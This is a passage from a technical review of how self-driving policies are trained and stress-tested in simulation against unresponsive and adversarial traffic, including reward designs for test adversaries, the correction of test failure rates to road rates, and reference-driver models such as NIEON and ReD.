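With a budget of a billion steps, this fixed 45.9% of the timeouts, but the policy then failed 4.9% of the drives it had previously completed. Most of the gain depended on the change of style, since retries in the original style raised the average score only from 58.5 to 59.8, compared with 66.6 for the full method. The starting point also mattered. Always restarting one second before the failure gave 62.8 and always restarting three seconds before gave 65.2, so the decisive mistake often comes well before the end.

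| Traffic | Original policy | After more self-play | After *CounterPlay* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 55.7 | 53.5 | 63.5 |
| IDM | 49.0 | 50.9 | 59.7 |
| SMART | 59.0 | 56.8 | 65.5 |
| A different self-play policy | 66.8 | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| Aggressive | 68.5 | 69.5 | 76.4 |
| Normal | 60.6 | 61.9 | 70.2 |
| Cautious | 49.4 | 51.0 | 56.7 |
| Mixture of the last three | 59.3 | 60.6 | 67.3 |

Compared with more self-play, *CounterPlay* gained 10.0 points in log replay, 8.8 among IDM cars, 8.7 among SMART cars and 5.7 among cautious ones. The researchers take the larger gains in the first three as a sign that the policy copes better with unfamiliar drivers. But more self-play had made the policy worse in log replay and among SMART cars, which inflates the gains in those two settings. Measured from the original policy, the improvement is still real and broad, but it isn't concentrated in traffic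 that doesn't respond, since the gain in log replay is 7.8 points, slightly below the average of 8.1.

Some of the waiting also came from the driving style chosen for the test. Switching the original policy from its normal to its aggressive setting, with no further training, raised its score from 58.5 to 69.9 but also raised its at-fault collision rate from 3.75% to 4.38%. After *CounterPlay*, the policy scored 73.6 in the aggressive setting with an at-fault collision rate of 1.92%, so the retries improved it in ways that the aggressive setting alone did not.

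### Five distortions and how to tell them apart

The training traffic can distort a policy in at least five ways, and a low score may come from any of them. Cornelisse and colleagues chose their three test settings because each can expose a different kind of failure. Separating all five takes more specific tests:

| Distortion | Test | Result that identifies it | Effect of lowering *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
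| Reliance on yielding | Replace drivers who react with drivers who move similarly but don't react | More at-fault collisions | Should reduce it |
| Excessive waiting | Have the other car stop and leave the way clear | The ego vehicle still waits | May cause it |
| Harsh evasion | Drive in ordinary traffic with no threat nearby | Hard braking or swerving | May cause it |
| Fitting to one adversary | Bring in a separately trained adversary of equal strength | More collisions than with the old one | Little effect by itself |
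| Loss of negotiation skill | Merge into a queue that makes room only for a car that edges in | The ego vehicle takes open gaps but never edges in | May cause it |

A policy learns to rely on other drivers yielding because a cut-in earns the same reward whether the gap was already there or another driver had to make it. The best evidence is in the detailed results of Distelzweig and colleagues. Their self-play policy caused collisions in 0.5% of interactive scenes in its own traffic, 4.6% among SMART cars and 21.2% in log replay. SMART's cars move much like the replayed ones, but they react to other cars. A rule-based IDM planner's rate rose only from 1.5% among SMART cars to 3.6% in log replay, which suggests that the difficulty of log replay alone does not explain the self-play policy's jump. However, the IDM planner seldom reached its goal, so it had fewer chances to crash. A falling *q*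 should reduce the reliance on yielding because cut-ins that need another driver to brake increasingly end in a crash.

Excessive waiting has the opposite cause. When too few drivers yield for going to be worthwhile, a policy that can't tell drivers apart learns to wait for all of them. A schedule that ends with too few yielding drivers could produce this, though no inspected failure comes from such a schedule. The timeouts in *CounterPlay* arose in self-play, so harsh traffic isn't the only cause. Distelzweig and colleagues saw a related effect in their hybrid planner, which assumes that other cars won't react to it. In interactive scenes, its score declined when it looked more than a second ahead, which they attribute to overly conservative choices.

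A policy may learn harsh evasion when attacks leave it no gentler way to avoid a crash. The clearest case is a policy from Zhang and colleagues that overreacted in ordinary traffic after training against attacks that were not required to be survivable. The acceleration figures from Guo and colleagues are too ambiguous to count as a second case. A falling *q* is less likely than an adversary to cause harsh evasion, because cars that ignore the ego vehicle don't pursue it. The risk grows if these unresponsive cars often appear too late for normal braking.

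None of these failure analyses examined a policy trained against a single adversary, so the evidence for overfitting to one is indirect. A policy can learn an adversary's patterns, such as always cutting in from the left, instead of learning to handle cut-ins. Self-play policies overfit to their partners in a similar way. Distelzweig and colleagues found that at-fault collisions rose from 0.5% to between 3.6% and 5.1% when policies drove among unfamiliar drivers who still reacted. Lowering *q* doesn't prevent this, because a policy can also overfit to unresponsive cars if they all follow one formula.

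Ordinary cross-play can miss a loss of negotiation skill. In the easier lane-swapping task of Mohseni-Kabir and colleagues, two cars trained together from scratch succeeded in 97.9% of episodes, but in each training run one car always waited for the other. Pairing cars from separate runs left success at 97.8%, because the same car had learned to go first in every run. The team found the problem only by counting which car reached its goal first. In a task where two robots cross paths, training from scratch led to less rigid habits, and success fell from 36.9% to 2.2% when the robots came from separate runs. With the team's two-stage curriculum, it fell only from 91.0% to 77.1%.

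If the schedule ends with almost no drivers yielding, the policy would lose the practice it needs to learn to negotiate, much as it does when it trains among recorded cars. Keeping some responsive drivers until the end of training should help, provided that they respond to a car that is still edging in. Standard IDM cars don't, because they brake only once the other car is in their lane.

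## Stress tests with unresponsive and adversarial traffic

A self-driving car on ordinary roads seldom meets the drivers who would expose its mistakes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, which is only about 64 crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that the self-driving cars were unlikely to be the main cause. These figures are good evidence about overall safety but weak evidence about specific situations, such as merging in front of someone who refuses to make room. Waymo (2026) now reports more than 220 million driverless miles, though software changes can make earlier miles less informative.

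A stress test keeps a finished policy fixed and fills the simulation with traffic that is likely to make it fail. In ordinary traffic, these failures may be too rare to observe. Suppose that drivers who ignore the ego vehicle make up 0.05% of its encounters, and that the policy crashes in 12% of those. In 10,000 ordinary encounters, it would meet about five such drivers and have a 55% chance of crashing with none of them. If half of the drivers ignored the ego vehicle, 10,000 encounters would produce about 600 crashes.

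### Raising the difficulty in steps

A tester can start with easy traffic and make it harder, most simply by lowering *q*, until the policy begins to crash. If each run contains one conflict, the crash rate changes linearly with *q*, as the success rate did in the gated schedule, so measuring it at two values of *q* is enough to calculate the rest. For example, if the invented policy crashes in 0.01% of encounters at *q* = 1, where every driver yields, and in 12% at *q* = 0, its crash rate halfway between is about 6%. Testing intermediate levels matters more when a scene contains several conflicts, because dodging one car can put the ego vehicle in the way of the next.

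It is more informative to make each encounter harder, for example by having an unresponsive car cut in 40 metres ahead, then 30, then 20. With an adversary, the tester can vary how strongly it opposes the ego vehicle. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, train a single adversary whose behaviour depends on an angle *α* between 0 and 90 degrees. Its reward at each step is

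$$\sin(\alpha)\,r_{\text{adv}}+\cos(\alpha)\,r_{\text{eff}}+\omega_p\,r_{\text{penalty}}+\omega_c\,r_{\text{collision}}.$$

The first term rewards disrupting the ego vehicle, such as by blocking it, and the second rewards the adversary for driving efficiently. The last two cover bad driving and collisions, and their weights *ω* stay the same at every angle. At 0 degrees, disruption earns the adversary no reward. At 30 degrees, disruption has a weight of 0.5 and efficiency 0.87, and at 60 degrees the two weights are swapped. The adversary observes *α*, so the tester can change the level of disruption without retraining the adversary. The policy under test doesn't observe *α*, so it can't adjust in advance to a harder round.

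Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search*, get their difficulty levels from the adversary's training history. They save copies of an adversary as it learns to cut in and obstruct the ego vehicle, then select the copies whose average reward had reached equally spaced fractions of its maximum. They record each selected copy driving in random traffic and label the recordings 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1. Finally, they train another network to reproduce this driving with the difficulty as an input, so it can also drive at levels between the labels.

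In the example drives, the adversary barely affects the ego vehicle at difficulty 0.2. At 0.5, it cuts in more aggressively, speeding up and slowing down sharply, and at 1 it keeps obstructing the ego vehicle until they collide. But the scale measures the adversary's success against one particular policy. A difficulty of 0.5 means that the adversary earned half its maximum reward, not that the ego vehicle crashes half as often. Another policy might even do worse at 0.5 than at 0.8.

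*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that when an existing driving system passes a hard test, it generally doesn't follow that it will pass the easier ones, although people tend to assume so. For example, a policy might brake for a violent cut-in yet fail to recognise a gentle one as a threat. A tester therefore has to run every difficulty level and report the crash rate at each, instead of looking only for the hardest level that the policy passes.

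### Searching for likely failures

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Lee (2018) demonstrated it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied it to cars and showed that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to run the search, found failures that were more likely than those a tree search found.

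The searching program is itself a reinforcement learner. At each step it chooses a disturbance, such as an error in a sensor reading or a movement by another car, and the system under test responds. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied AST to a commercial planner for self-driving lorries. In their scenario a car cuts in ahead of the lorry, and the program adds errors to the lorry's estimate of the car's position. The reward is

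$$r=\begin{cases}\log p(a_t) & \text{at each step of the run,}\\ 0 & \text{if the run ends in a collision,}\\ -\alpha-c\,d_{\min} & \text{if it ends without one.}\end{cases}$$

Here *p*(*a*) is the probability density of the error *a*, and *d*<sub>min</sub> is the shortest distance between the vehicles during the run. In the main experiments *α* was 5,000 and *c* was 1,000, so a run with no collision and a *d*<sub>min</sub> of 2 metres lost 7,000 at the end. Among runs that end in a collision, the one with the most probable errors scores highest.

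The same reward would work with unresponsive drivers instead of sensor errors. If 0.05% of drivers ignore the ego vehicle, one such driver adds log 0.0005, or about −7.6, to the score, and two add −15.2. The program would therefore search first for a crash that needs only one unresponsive driver.

The lorry results show that this search can find collisions that random testing misses, but they are easy to misread. The lorry never collided in 2,000 runs with random errors, a result that alone is still consistent with a crash rate as high as 0.15%. When AST chose the errors, the lorry collided in 94.6% of 300 runs. A second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, produced collisions in only 3.1%. That method generates sequences of errors, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model on them and repeats.

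The second method's crashes were far more plausible. The log-probabilities in its failures added up to about −1,491 on average, compared with −2,870 for AST. Taken at face value, this gap makes a typical AST failure roughly 10^600 times less probable, though part of the gap may come from runs of different lengths. The penalty for not crashing was so large that almost any collision scored better than none. In trial runs, lowering *α* from 10,000 to 500 cut the collision rate from 96% to 45% but made the errors much more probable.

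AST also kept finding the same kind of crash. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) had already reported this problem, and a tendency to find unavoidable failures, in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. They changed the reward to steer the search towards other failures. Warner and colleagues class four of the second method's nine collisions as unavoidable because the lorry would have had to brake harder than it can. But the required braking exceeded that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average, so earlier braking might have prevented some of them.

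### Adversaries with a reward for crashes

An adversary that learns only to make the ego vehicle crash will usually ram it, which reveals nothing useful. Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave each adversary a personal reward for reaching its own destination and a share of another reward when the ego vehicle failed. An adversary that drove absurdly lost its personal reward. To decide which adversaries should share the reward for a failure, the program reran it with one adversary at a time, then with pairs, until it found those that could cause the failure.

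*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a simpler reward. The adversary earns 1 if only the ego vehicle crashes, 0.5 if both cars do, −1 if only the adversary does, and 0 otherwise. This favours manoeuvres that crash the ego vehicle but not the adversary, such as forcing the ego vehicle into a third car. But ramming still earns 0.5, so the adversary does better by ramming reliably than by trying a manoeuvre that works less than half the time and otherwise earns nothing.

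Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, deal with ramming directly. Their adversary shares a simulated two-lane highway with the policy under test, and its total reward is

$$R=\sum_t\max\left(0,\ \frac{d_{\text{safe}}(t)-d(t)}{d_{\text{safe}}(t)}\right)+B.$$

The sum rewards the adversary for driving closer to the ego vehicle than the safe distance. *B* is a bonus of 30 for a valid collision, meaning one in which the adversary left the ego vehicle enough room to react. If the adversary cut in or braked too close, or accelerated into the ego vehicle from behind, the collision is invalid and *B* becomes

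$$-\frac{d_{\text{safe}}-d}{5},$$

with both distances taken at the moment the unsafe manoeuvre began. When the adversary is ahead in the same lane, the safe distance in metres is

$$d_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v_{\text{ego}}^2-v_{\text{adv}}^2}{2\times 5}+0.2\,v_{\text{ego}}+5.$$

This assumes that both cars can brake at 5 m/s² and that the ego vehicle reacts within 0.2 seconds. A separate formula covers cars in different lanes.

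If the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and the adversary cuts in at 25 m/s, the safe distance is 27.5 + 6 + 5 = 38.5 metres. If the adversary cuts in only 20 metres ahead and causes a crash, it receives a penalty of 3.7. It also receives a reward of about 0.48 for each step at that distance, so eight such steps offset the penalty. An invalid crash can therefore still yield a small net reward, but far less than the 30 for a valid one.

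After training, the program searches for new starting positions, lanes and speeds from which the adversary's manoeuvres in the recorded failures also cause a valid crash. The adversary, which reacted to the ego vehicle during training, only replays its recorded actions in this search, while the policy under test responds as usual.

With the same number of test runs, this method found 60–70% more valid failures than the trained adversary alone. For each of two driving policies, it produced roughly 200 distinct failures, which Humeniuk and colleagues grouped into about 12 patterns to make them much easier for a developer to review. The criterion for a valid failure is lenient, however. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, an 11-metre gap is safe under the formula, but the ego vehicle covers that distance in less than 0.4 seconds. If the car ahead braked hard, a human driver who took a full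 second to react would hit it.

Other methods keep the adversary's behavior close to human driving. In *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, Hao, Cui and colleagues (2023) first train a model to imitate recorded drivers. They reward the adversary for colliding or getting dangerously close, but its reward also depends on how far its action probabilities depart from the model's. They argue that without this restraint, adversaries produce strange crashes, such as two cars meeting rear to rear, which make safety reports misleading. *SaFeR* (2026) restricts the adversary to moves that are fairly probable under a model of human traffic, and adds a learned limit intended to rule out inevitable collisions. Recorded traffic contains few emergencies, though, so a model of human driving is probably least reliable in the situations where these adversaries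 operate.

### From a test score to a failure rate on the road

A search can show how a policy fails, but to estimate how often it will fail on the road, the tester has to know how common each kind of encounter is.

The invented policy from the start of this section crashes in 12% of encounters with unresponsive drivers and in 0.01% of the rest. If each kind makes up half of the test, the raw failure rate is

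$$0.5\times 12\%+0.5\times 0.01\%\approx 6.0\%.$$

On the road only 0.05% of drivers are unresponsive, so the corrected rate is

$$0.0005\times 12\%+0.9995\times 0.01\%\approx 0.016\%.$$

This amounts to weighting each unresponsive encounter in the test by 0.001 and every other encounter by almost 2. Without this weighting, the rate is about 375 times too high.

The correction is only as good as the 0.05%, which is hard to measure because such drivers are rare:

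| True share of unresponsive drivers | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.011% |
| 0.05% | 0.016% |
| 0.1% | 0.022% |
| 0.5% | 0.070% |

An error in the estimated share of unresponsive drivers can also reverse a comparison between policies. Suppose a second policy fails in 6% of unresponsive encounters and 0.02% of the rest. Its raw failure rate in the test is 3.0%, half that of the first policy. But its corrected rate is 0.023%, higher than the first policy's 0.016%. The second policy is safer on the road only if more than about 0.17% of drivers are unresponsive, so a developer whose estimate is off by a factor of four could release the less safe policy. The policy that Zhang and colleagues trained against unsurvivable attacks similarly crashed less in emergencies and more on ordinary highways.

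Concentrating on difficult drivers also makes the crash rate with ordinary drivers harder to measure. In a test of 10,000 encounters, the first policy meets 5,000 drivers who yield and crashes with 0.5 of them on average. There is a 61% chance that it crashes with none of them, in which case the corrected estimate would be about 0.006%, less than half the true risk. A single crash would raise the estimate to about 0.026%. The tester would have to simulate a million encounters with yielding drivers to expect 100 crashes with them.

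Results from a trained adversary are even harder to correct, because nobody knows how often real drivers make the moves it has learned. AST assigns a probability to every disturbance, but the results depend on where those probabilities come from. Warner and colleagues took theirs from a required limit on the size of sensor errors, not from measurements of a real sensor. Their method can show whether the planner copes with any sensor that meets the requirement, but it can't produce a crash rate for a lorry on the road.

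### When the test becomes training material

Once a test has exposed failures, the obvious next step is to train on the solvable ones. This may well improve the policy, but it makes the test less informative, because the crash rate will fall whether the policy has learned to handle dangerous drivers in general or has only overfit to this adversary.

*Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning* has this weakness. It tests its final ego policy, which was trained among the adversaries, in 100 runs with adversarial traffic on a three-lane highway. The policy earned more reward and lasted longer than the one trained among IDM cars. This shows that the training helped against this kind of adversary, but not that it would help against attacks absent from training.

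Testing against a held-out adversary, one that the developer never uses for training, can help show whether a policy has improved only against the adversary it trained with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that training on adversary A reduces crashes from 30% to 5% in tests with A, but only from 28% to 20% in tests with held-out adversary B. Most of the improvement is specific to A. The developer could also train a new adversary against the updated policy. If it causes crashes in 25% of runs, the policy still has many weaknesses that A no longer finds.

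The held-out adversary should differ in more than its random starting point, because adversaries with the same reward may learn the same attack. It also becomes less useful as a test if the developer keeps adjusting the policy until the held-out score improves, even without training on the held-out scenes.

An adversary can test a policy it wasn't trained against. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary against a single planner. They judged that a careful driver would have avoided 88.7% of the crashes it caused. When they substituted two other planners without retraining the adversary, the shares were 87.8% and 86.0%. Because these are shares of crashes, they don't show whether the adversary caused as many crashes with the new planners.

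Updating a policy can also introduce new faults. Lee describes a version of AST that compares two systems and searches for situations where only one fails. A developer could use it to look for crashes that the old policy avoids and the new one causes.

### Which crashes a careful driver would have avoided

Every stress test eventually becomes so difficult that no driver could avoid a crash. To distinguish those crashes from real failures, developers and regulators put a reference driver, a computer model of a careful human, in the same situation. If the model avoids a collision, the tested system's collision counts as a failure.

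UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, already includes this idea. In the text reproduced by Lexploria, a legal research service, an active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The regulation includes reference drivers for judging what is preventable when another car cuts in, leaves the lane to reveal a slower vehicle, or brakes ahead.

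Whether a crash counts as avoidable depends heavily on how fast the reference driver reacts. If a car cuts in 12 metres ahead, travelling 10 m/s slower, and the car behind can brake at 7 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 7 metres while the car behind brakes to match speed. It also shrinks before braking starts, by 2 metres if the driver reacts in 0.2 seconds, which is short enough to avoid the crash, or by 10 metres if the driver takes a second, which is not.

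Xiao and colleagues show that whether a crash counts as the planner's failure can depend on the standard used to judge it. Their adversary tries to cause collisions that a reference driver would have avoided. At each step, the program scores the surrounding cars by how much of a threat they could pose, and it switches the attack to another car only if that car scores highest for several steps in a row. Under the three published standards they used to judge the resulting crashes, 79.7%, 88.7% and 97.1% were avoidable. Overall, 73.8% of the crashes were avoidable under all three standards and 2.2% under none. The remaining 24% were avoidable under some standards but not others.

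The 88.7% share was about twice that of the best competing method, so the adversary produces more useful crashes. But the share fell to 57.5% at roundabouts. The reference driver there responds mainly by braking, which helps less when cars approach from the side.

A reference driver can also be less capable than a real one. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tested the two models from Regulation 157 on 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. One model generally braked later than the human drivers and crashed in three cases. A regulator relying on it would have excused an automated car for crashes that real people had avoided. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because the sample included no cases in which the human crashed.

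*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares the collisions and injuries of Waymo's system with those of a reference driver in the same scenarios. The reference driver is called NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Waymo sets how strict the test is by changing NIEON's response time, which is roughly like choosing a human driver who reacts faster or slower.

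*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) applied this comparison to reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's system prevented 12 of 16 collisions and reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%. The difference of two collisions is small, but Waymo's system also had the lower injury risk in every case. NIEON is a demanding standard in one respect, since no real driver is always attentive.

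In June 2026, Waymo (2026) introduced a virtual human driver called ReD, short for Reference Driver. While NIEON mainly models when a person would react, ReD also models what the person expects other road users to do, whether the person brakes or swerves, and how that decision changes as the situation develops. ReD can avoid conflicts before they begin, and it runs without human annotation, so Waymo could apply it to thousands of scenarios. Waymo uses ReD to assess its own cars and has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can examine a benchmark that the company helped to design.

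*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the underlying model. It predicts several possible paths for the other car, giving more weight to those that obey traffic rules. A measure of surprise builds up as events depart from the model's preferred outcomes. When surprise reaches a threshold, the model searches for a new plan that balances avoiding a crash against the drawbacks of braking hard, leaving the lane and losing speed. In one example, a car ahead brakes suddenly and the simulated driver takes 1.4 seconds to respond, with 0.6 seconds to notice, 0.6 to decide and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake.

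The model reproduces human failures as well as human successes. When an oncoming car drifted straight towards it at a shallow angle, it crashed in 82.3% of simulations, and most people in a driving simulator crashed too. Letting the model consider ten times as many plans reduced its crash rate to 51.6%. It is therefore better to estimate the probability that a careful driver would have avoided a collision than to give a yes or no answer.

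Schumann and colleagues tested the model at a junction where another car turned right on red into its lane without stopping. The model often crashed, as people did, partly because it predicted that the other car would yield. When they removed the assumption that others follow the rules, the model reacted sooner and avoided nearly every crash. They kept the assumption because without it the model drove with unrealistic caution when there was no conflict.

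A policy that relies too much on others yielding could therefore crash at this junction and still look no worse than a careful human. To catch that, a tester could run the reference driver with and without the expectation and inspect the crashes avoided only without it. The model also assumes that the other car won't react to it, which suits tests with unresponsive traffic, but it can't be used to predict how a careful human would merge when the other driver might make room.
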